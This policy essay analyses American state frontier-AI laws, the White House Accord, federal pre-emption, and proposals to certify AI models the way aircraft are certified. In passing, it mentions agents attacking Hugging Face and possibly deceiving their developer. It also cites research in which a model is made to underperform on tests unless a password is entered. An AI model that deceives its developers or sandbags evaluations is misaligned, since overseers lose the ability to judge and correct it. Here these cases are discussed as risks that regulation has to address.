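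## American state laws and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. A developer that sells across the country must follow all three state laws, so rivals of similar size face much the same written duties. But the laws mostly require each developer to follow rules it wrote for itself, and only Illinois requires an outside audit.

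### Three laws with a common core

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that legislators then replaced much of the act's text with California's. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

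The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also borrows heavily. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is almost identical.

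| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027, framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| **Who has the heavier duties** | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| **What those developers publish** | A safety framework, and a risk summary for each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
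| **Outside audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Main enforcer** | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| **Largest penalty for a first violation** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The New York and California laws may diverge. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's financial regulator has broad authority to write rules under the RAISE Act, so it could add duties that California lacks without new legislation.

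The start dates favour companies that are already large. These companies had almost 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audit duty. A company that first passes the revenue threshold in 2029 will have 90 days to hire an auditor.

### What each developer promises

Illinois requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and which safeguards it then applies. The law does not specify what those approaches must be, but it penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. Lawyers will probably advise companies to promise less, because a company that promises ten tests and runs nine violates the law, while one that promises five and runs all five complies.

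A developer can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could drop a test, release a model and announce the change afterwards. The competitor clauses in AI developers' frameworks are compatible with this arrangement, since a company that relaxes its safeguards under one is still following its framework.

One part of the Illinois law does restrict arguments based on what rivals have done. A developer may ignore the risk from information its model provides if that information is already public, but not if the only other source is another AI model. So it cannot leave help with biological weapons out of its risk assessment just because a competitor's model gives the same help.

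The penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer saves $30 million by testing less than it promised. Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the Attorney General would have to prove at least eleven violations before the penalties exceeded the saving. A single fine under the EU's AI Act could be far larger. Bad publicity and later lawsuits may deter a company more than these penalties do.

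The Illinois law also covers developers' internal use of frontier models, which the EU Code of Practice handles late. A large developer must normally send the state a summary of the risks from this use every three months, whether or not it sells the models. But the law's definition of a serious incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face that hurt nobody would count only if it did catastrophic damage or if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself.

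From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts but no evidence of safety, so although the requirement resembles a condition of sale, it does not make sale depend on showing that a model is safe. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

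### Two developers on either side of a threshold

Suppose developers A and B each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models are equally dangerous. A had revenue of $510 million last year and B had $490 million. In Illinois, A must maintain a framework, publish risk summaries, hire an auditor and report on internal use. If this costs A a hypothetical $6 million a year, that is about 1.2% of its revenue.

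B only has to publish a short report for each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. If B's sales grow by $21 million, it also takes on the $6 million cost, which is over a quarter of the new revenue.

A company that is growing quickly would keep this advantage for a year or two. A laboratory with billions in investment and nothing on sale could keep it much longer while training models as capable as A's. The law counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer or that the developer controls, so Google could not gain this advantage by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But the law doesn't count the revenue of an outside investor without control, however rich that investor is.

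A third developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of the three laws, although the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so splitting the training into two stages would not keep the developer below the limit. But if it found a more efficient way to train, it could stay below the limit and sell a model as dangerous as A's without any of A's duties.

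The revenue threshold spares small companies a fixed cost that would weigh more heavily on them, as certification did on Mitsubishi. But it does so by exempting them from the risk assessment, so the public gets less evidence about B's model than about A's.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, but no state body accredits it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states.

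The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety provisions, which include following its own framework. The auditor can recommend improvements, but a weak framework that the developer follows faithfully would pass. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can make it read them on the premises and restrict its notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy.

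Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules do not remove the auditor's incentive to win another contract. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. A lenient auditor that keeps its client for five years earns $10 million, while a strict one that loses the client after the first report earns $2 million. Both have obeyed the fee rule, because the fee for each audit did not depend on what the auditor found.

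Shipowners have the same power over classification societies, but when an owner switches societies, the leading ones require the new society to get a list of overdue repairs from the old one. Illinois has no equivalent rule for developers that change auditors, although outsiders can compare the published reports and may notice if a serious finding disappears. The report must also include the auditor's methods, its conflict-of-interest procedures and the lead auditor's signature, so a careless auditor risks its reputation.

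Anthropic, one of the companies that will face these audits, helped to shape them. The Daily Herald reports that amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the group Secure AI. The amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The clearer terms probably made the audit more workable, and the delay gives auditors time to hire people who understand frontier models.

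### California's rules for auditors

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought this would give the young AI auditing industry enough time to grow. The final law does not require audits, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors.

The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of AI controls needed for compliance with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could apply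 as soon as the audit ends.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of the bill as premature. Its representative argued that a registry without clear standards would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The objection has merit, because registration shows who an auditor is and what rules of conduct it must follow, but not whether its tests are any good. However, this supports writing standards more than it supports leaving auditors unregistered.

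The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". An applicant must describe its qualifications and propose its own benchmarks and methods. The state must publish its criteria for designation by 2028 and set up procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an organisation to take payment from the company it assesses if the payment is at market rates and does not depend on the result.

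Developers do not have to use one of these organisations, but they might want to. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court must treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Developers that expect to be in court and can pass the audit easily benefit most.

Designation could work for AI auditors as EU recognition does for classification societies, by making official status worth more to them than any one customer. But if two designated organisations use different methods, a developer can choose the organisation with the easier method and still advertise that a designated organisation assessed its model. An earlier draft would have reduced this problem by having a state commission publish both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection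 Committee. Under the final law, working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies advise on standards instead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It lists four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

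- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

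Meta signed the Accord but has not signed the EU Code. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code but are not among the six companies in the Accord. No Chinese developer signed either, so American companies that keep the Accord's promises may bear costs that some competitors avoid.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a test method. The companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards, but until those standards exist, each company decides what "operating as intended" means. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, so its findings need not reach rivals.

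The board committee is the most useful addition to what the state laws require. At Boeing, people who had doubts about the 737 MAX often did not pass them on. A committee that hears directly from the auditor might learn of a similar problem before a launch, although its members still owe their duties to the company's shareholders.

Outsiders can see little of what the companies have done since. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised to do so before the Accord. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the audit firm EY, urges boards to oversee AI more actively. EY could gain business from such advice. The Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

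### The case for one federal rule

Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, almost three weeks before it signed the Accord. This is consistent with the company's later complaint that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. In the two-firm example, each firm gains from a rule that binds both. But OpenAI would also gain if a weak federal law replaced stronger state laws, so general support for national regulation is weak evidence of how much assurance a company is willing to accept.

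In June, Trump signed an order on voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described the order as an important step. A company gives up little by welcoming a voluntary review, since it can decline if a rival is about to launch.

The usual argument for a single federal rule is that companies cannot easily follow many different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

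These numbers cover state AI laws of every kind. The three frontier laws have the same thresholds and much of the same text, so a company that already follows the strictest has little more to do to comply with the others. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and that these businesses may withdraw from some states. That is a good objection to many consumer laws, but the heavier duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

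The better argument for a federal rule is that Congress could set a common safety standard, give one agency the staff to check compliance, and impose penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue, none of which the states have done. Foreign authorities would also have a single American regulator to deal with, as the European aviation regulator EASA has in the FAA.

Illinois law already lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's rules on audits and incident reports, if the state's emergency agency finds the federal requirements equivalent. A developer that then breaks the federal requirements also violates state law. The current Accord would not qualify, because it does not require incidents to be reported to the government.

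### State laws as a floor or a trial

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test ideas for Congress (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The history of the audit requirement supports him, since California considered it and dropped it, and Illinois adopted it a year later. Once the first audit reports appear, Congress will be able to see whether auditors found anything, what they charged and whether developers switched to more lenient auditors.

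The trial is limited because all the large developers will face the Illinois audit, leaving no similar group of unaudited companies for comparison. But researchers could compare each company's conduct before and after 2028, and compare audited developers with those just below the revenue threshold.

Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Such a law would be a floor, which states could exceed. If Congress instead set a ceiling, which would stop states from requiring more, and included no audit requirement, it would remove the only mandatory outside check in these three laws before anyone had tried it.

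Under a floor, a developer would gain nothing by moving from Illinois to Texas if it still had to follow Illinois law to offer its model in Illinois. It would gain only by leaving the Illinois market, which few large developers would want to do. The risk of relocation is greater if a state's rules apply only to companies with offices or data centres there, because offices and data centres are easier to move than customers.

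### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

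An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure can still affect state legislation. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's bill on frontier AI was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a lighter one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

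Congress has come closer to a compromise. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected. Fiefia, one of them, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

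In July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws cover risk transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The word "new" might protect duties that a state has already enacted, but a developer could argue that an audit duty starting in 2028 is new.

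Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the bar on state laws with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. No federal statute had overridden the frontier laws by early December, so California's law remained in force and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January.

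The new Congress meets in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, so a federal floor would probably need Trump's consent.

A floor would also require someone to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose Congress required an audit every two years by an auditor that a federal agency selects. Illinois requires an audit every year but lets the developer choose the auditor. A developer could argue that the Illinois requirement is weaker and no longer applies, while the state could argue that it is stronger because the audits are twice as frequent.

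## Proposals to certify frontier AI as aircraft are certified

*Certified Safe*, published in 2024, proposes that the United States require developers of frontier AI to get official approval before selling a model, which neither the EU nor any American state requires. It adapts the FAA's type certification and assigns the work to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, perhaps within the Department of Energy. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California, New York and Illinois now use. No known model had reached that threshold when the proposal appeared.

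### From the training plan to deployment

An aircraft manufacturer may build a prototype before it has a type certificate. But under *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission to train its model, because someone could steal the model or misuse it inside the company as soon as it exists. A board of officials and independent experts would review the developer's application, which would describe the design, training data, computing power, safeguards and data centre security.

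The developer would also have to predict, within a stated margin, how well the model will perform at several points during training. Suppose it predicts that the model will score 40 to 50 on a test of hacking skill halfway through training, and the model scores 70. The developer would then have to revise its later predictions and might have to tighten security. In an extreme case, the board could halt training. A developer could avoid such surprises by predicting very high scores, but it would then have to pay for safeguards it may not need.

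The agency and the developer prepare for the tests while the model trains, which usually takes several months. The agency leads on the certification basis, and the developer leads on the experiments that will show compliance. Aviation requirements can be as precise as a minimum climb gradient of 1.2% for a twin-engine aircraft that has reached 400 feet. *Certified Safe* suggests that an AI counterpart could be a low rate of harmful answers on a test for social bias. A model that can browse the internet might also have to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors. Both requirements would be fairly easy to check, but meeting them would not show that a model cannot help with a biological attack.

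After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. The proposal advises the agency to consider keeping secret which experiments it repeats, and to build up private tests. This would make it harder for a developer to guess where poor work might go unnoticed than it is for an aircraft manufacturer that has seen EASA's work plan. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to offer it in a more limited way.

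The agency's approval sets the conditions under which the developer may offer the model. The approval needs no regular renewal, but the developer must retest the model as better testing methods appear, report incidents and admit inspectors. The agency can suspend or revoke the approval if the developer breaks the conditions.

### Small firms, delay and China

*Certified Safe* rates each obstacle to its scheme as shallow, deep or uncertain. In its chapter on competition, it rates the burden on small and new companies as shallow, because few of them can afford to train a model above the threshold and the government could subsidise those that do. It concedes that experienced firms may get faster approvals and that large ones may lobby for rules that suit them.

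This rating looks too optimistic, partly because of a forecast the proposal cites. Training a model with the capabilities expected at the threshold cost over $150 million in 2024 and is forecast to cost $1 million by 2028. If certification cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would add about 3% to the 2024 training cost but would be five times the 2028 cost. The agency would have to exempt cheap models that are as dangerous as the expensive ones it once certified, or impose this burden on much smaller companies. Subsidies would help with the cost, but Mitsubishi's experience with the SpaceJet suggests that a newcomer also needs people with certification experience.

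The proposal gives more weight to delay, which it rates as a deep problem because the United States could lose its lead over China. It predicts that reviews will become faster with experience. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the number of approvals rose. But the proposal states that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so an 11-month review would use up almost all of even the longest lead.

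David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made the same objection to Anthropic's call for an FAA-style regulator. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. He also argued that China would not adopt the same constraints, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Fortune answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airliner manufacturing does, but Boeing's main competitor has to meet equivalent rules, whereas Sacks expects that Chinese AI developers would not.

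The United States could require the same approval from Chinese developers that want American customers, which would limit the disadvantage to sales elsewhere and to uses that involve no sale. But a Chinese developer would submit a finished model whose training no American official had observed. The agency would have to do without evidence from training or rely on a Chinese regulator for it.

A queue can also distort competition between developers that face the same rule. If two companies apply on the same day and the agency takes six weeks to review one model and ten to review the other, the first company can sell its model for a month before the second. A month matters far more for an AI model than for an airliner that will sell for decades. A legal deadline would make the wait more predictable. The American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended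 this to 180 days in 1962. But if a model could go on sale as soon as the deadline passed, a developer would gain by submitting evidence that takes a long time to read.

AI developers may have more reason than aircraft manufacturers to avoid cheating. They would need approval for a new model every year or two, so a company caught cheating could face slower reviews when it needed to keep up with competitors. Boeing seldom needs a certificate for an all-new design, and *Certified Safe* suggests that this may help explain its conduct over the 737 MAX. The incentive would be weakest for a developer that believed its next model would decide the race.

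### Certifying countries

A national agency cannot control AI training in other countries. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors propose an international body that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether each country oversees its developers to an agreed standard. Member countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from a country that failed, and could stop selling that country specialised chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the paper in its review of treaty proposals.

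The scheme would combine ICAO's audits of countries with the kind of market penalty that the FAA imposes when a foreign authority fails its assessment. Even a careful developer would be penalized if its government failed the audit, as Mexico's airlines were after the FAA downgraded the country. Because the audit would not examine individual models, a certified country could still approve a dangerous one, and importing countries would need something like validation to catch it.

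An import ban has little effect on a developer that sells only at home, just as COMAC can sell the C919 in China without EASA's approval. If proper oversight would cost a country's developers $300 million a year, and they earn $200 million from member countries, they would be better off outside the scheme. A ban on chip sales that cost them another $500 million would make joining worthwhile. That ban would stop working if the country learned to make good chips itself.

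The scheme could reach some of these developers through their customers. A carmaker that designs its cars with an uncertified country's AI might lose its exports, and would press its government for better oversight or switch to another model. Aviation has no such indirect pressure. But it would be hard to prove that a carmaker had used such AI, because a customs officer can see who made a car but not which AI model its engineers used.

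### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. He had previously supported laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety practices, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and rules written then might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity.

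In November the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

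| | *Certified Safe* | Amodei | British committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | A federal agency | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Independent evaluators, with a new regulator to enforce the rules |
| **What officials can stop** | Training and deployment | Deployment, including models already released | High-risk training and testing, deployment, and services already running |
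| **What counts as too dangerous** | A list of requirements for each model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Limits set by ministers |

Amodei wants the government's power confined to four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wants protection against political favouritism. The narrow scope would make the tests easier to write and make it harder for a government to block a model for unrelated reasons. President Trump's threat to withdraw Bombardier's aircraft certification during a trade dispute shows that such interference is a real danger.

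His willingness to use private evaluators is riskier. *Certified Safe* argues against private regulators because there would be too few models to support a competitive market, the firms would have little reason to share what they learned, and a frontier model is too valuable to hand to a small company. If developers could choose among authorised evaluators, they might also pick lenient ones, as shipowners can. The government could prevent this by assigning an evaluator to each model and setting the fee.

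The British committee would give the power to stop a model to a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The institute would supply technical evidence, the regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would answer to Parliament for the level of risk they accept. The institute now depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Keeping it separate from the regulator might help it keep their trust, though developers may still be guarded if they expect their test results to reach the regulator.

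A committee can only recommend a law. A British law alone would put limited pressure on American companies because they could launch elsewhere first, as they can under the EU's AI Act.

### AI has no airworthiness code

The FAA can hold Boeing and Airbus to the same limits because those limits already exist. *Certified Safe* rates two tasks as deep problems for AI: writing a complete list of requirements, and finding experiments that show a model meets them. Regulators have little experience of large-scale harm from AI, and several minor weaknesses may combine into a serious one. Tests also stop being informative within a few years, as models reach the maximum score.

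OpenAI's own proposal for federal regulation has the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds or who would assess the models.

Without precise requirements, the same rule can place very different burdens on different developers. For example, under a rule that a model must give no significant help to someone making a biological weapon, an agency might let developer A show compliance in a two-week trial with 20 beginners but ask developer B for a six-month trial with 200. An AI agency could publish what it required of each developer, as the FAA does with special conditions, but leave out details that would help an attacker or let developers train their models to pass the tests.

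Proponents think regulation can begin before a complete code exists. *Certified Safe* recommends starting with broad principles and replacing them with precise rules as the agency gains experience. The agency could also require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard it could apply without calculating an exact probability of disaster. This is a sensible way to start, but the first applicants would face more uncertainty than later ones, as COMAC has in seeking European certification for the C919.

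### Models that change every few weeks

*Certified Safe* assumes that a developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in autumn 2026. If each had needed six weeks of testing, the agency would still have been testing the first when the fourth was ready.

Aviation authorities review minor changes to aircraft lightly or not at all. *Certified Safe* has a similar rule for changes that fix a newly discovered danger. The developer tells the agency and may have to repeat some tests, but normally keeps the model on the market. The British committee wants a new assessment whenever a model's capabilities, safeguards or uses change materially.

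If only material changes require a new review, a developer could split a large improvement into small ones and avoid a review that its rival has to undergo. To prevent this, the agency should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested.

Better training methods create another way around the rule. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, in a little over two years, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that needs 10^26 today. A latecomer could then sell an equally dangerous model without a certificate, though its older rival had paid for one. The proposal would let the agency change the threshold and use several tiers, with lighter duties for smaller models.

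### Remote access, copies and open weights

Certification would be harder to enforce for AI models than for airliners, which airlines cannot import secretly, because someone in London can use a model that runs in a data centre abroad. A government can still require a foreign developer to get approval if the developer has offices, business customers or bank accounts in the country. It has much less influence over a free service with none of these. Requiring approval would therefore protect careful developers better when they compete for business customers than when they compete for casual users.

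Officials must also confirm that the model on sale is the one they approved. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Researchers have shown that a developer could similarly make a model perform like a weaker one unless the user enters a password. A developer could also have one model certified and secretly sell another. FAA inspectors can check a part against its drawing, but an inspector of AI models would need reliable records of the training and of the model running on the developer's computers. The proposal describes methods for producing such records as promising but still rates the problem as deep.

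Copying does have one advantage for a regulator, because one set of tests can cover every unaltered copy of a model. Digital copies are identical, whereas two aircraft built to the same design can differ because of a manufacturing mistake. However, a flaw that the tests miss will be in every copy too.

That advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and no authority can reliably recall their copies. *Certified Safe* suggests testing such a model after the kinds of retraining users could do. The British committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that developers cannot reverse.

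A developer that releases its weights would then face heavier testing than one that keeps an identical model on its own servers. This difference is justified because an open release is harder to correct, whoever makes it. A foreign developer could still publish an untested model and gain users in a country that requires certification. That country's government could forbid companies to build products on the model, which would protect certified developers' sales to businesses, but it could not easily stop private use.

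### When a developer profits without selling

Boeing earns money from a new airliner by delivering it, so it can't profit much from an uncertified one. An AI developer can profit from an unreleased model by using it to help build the next one, so a rule that applied only to sales would leave the same gap as the EU Code does.

*Certified Safe* deals with this by requiring permission to train and by treating use inside the company as deployment that needs approval. But a company could secretly copy a model as soon as its training ends. If internal checks take four weeks for each generation of models, a developer that skipped them for three generations would gain 12 weeks on an honest rival, about the usual gap between the leading American companies. The agency could detect a large training run from the computing power it uses, but it would have more trouble detecting a few hundred engineers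 using the finished model. The proposal relies heavily on employees to report such breaches and calls for laws to protect and reward them.

The British committee also wants controls on training, testing and internal use. Amodei includes automated AI research among his four risks, but his essay proposes government power over deployment without saying whether that includes use inside the company. This would be the most important point to settle in his plan, because he expects progress to speed up further as AI helps build better AI.

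### Do countries accept each other's tests?

No country can yet recognise another's approval of a frontier model the way EASA recognises an FAA finding, because no such approvals exist. So far, governments have tested models together. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and an international network of such institutes, formed the same year, has run joint exercises. This work helps officials learn whether they get the same result from the same test. But the institutes had no authority to keep o1 off the market, so neither government gave up any control by working with the other.

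In late November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he hoped the G20 would agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* lists independent checks on how developers manage risk among his aims. The AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

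Common standards would be a useful start, since the FAA and EASA rely on each other's findings only because their airworthiness rules are so similar. But a compact under which each country arranges independent checks would not settle whose result counts when two evaluators disagree. The FAA and EASA defer to whichever of them issued the rule, but no single country would own a shared AI standard, so the compact's members would need another way to settle disputes.

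The United States may be the hardest country to bring in. Most leading developers are American, so under an aviation-style system the American regulator would do most of the first certifications, as the FAA does for Boeing. Yet the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American testing centre at about $10 million, one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Other countries would rely on an American authority with far fewer resources than the British one checking its work. Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails.

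The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. It could help the two governments warn each other of dangerous incidents, but they would need much more before either accepted the other's safety tests. Even with a detailed agreement between EASA and the CAAC, EASA is still examining the C919 airliner years after China certified it. American and Chinese officials could start by running the same tests on a model whose weights are already public, then compare the results without revealing a company's secrets.
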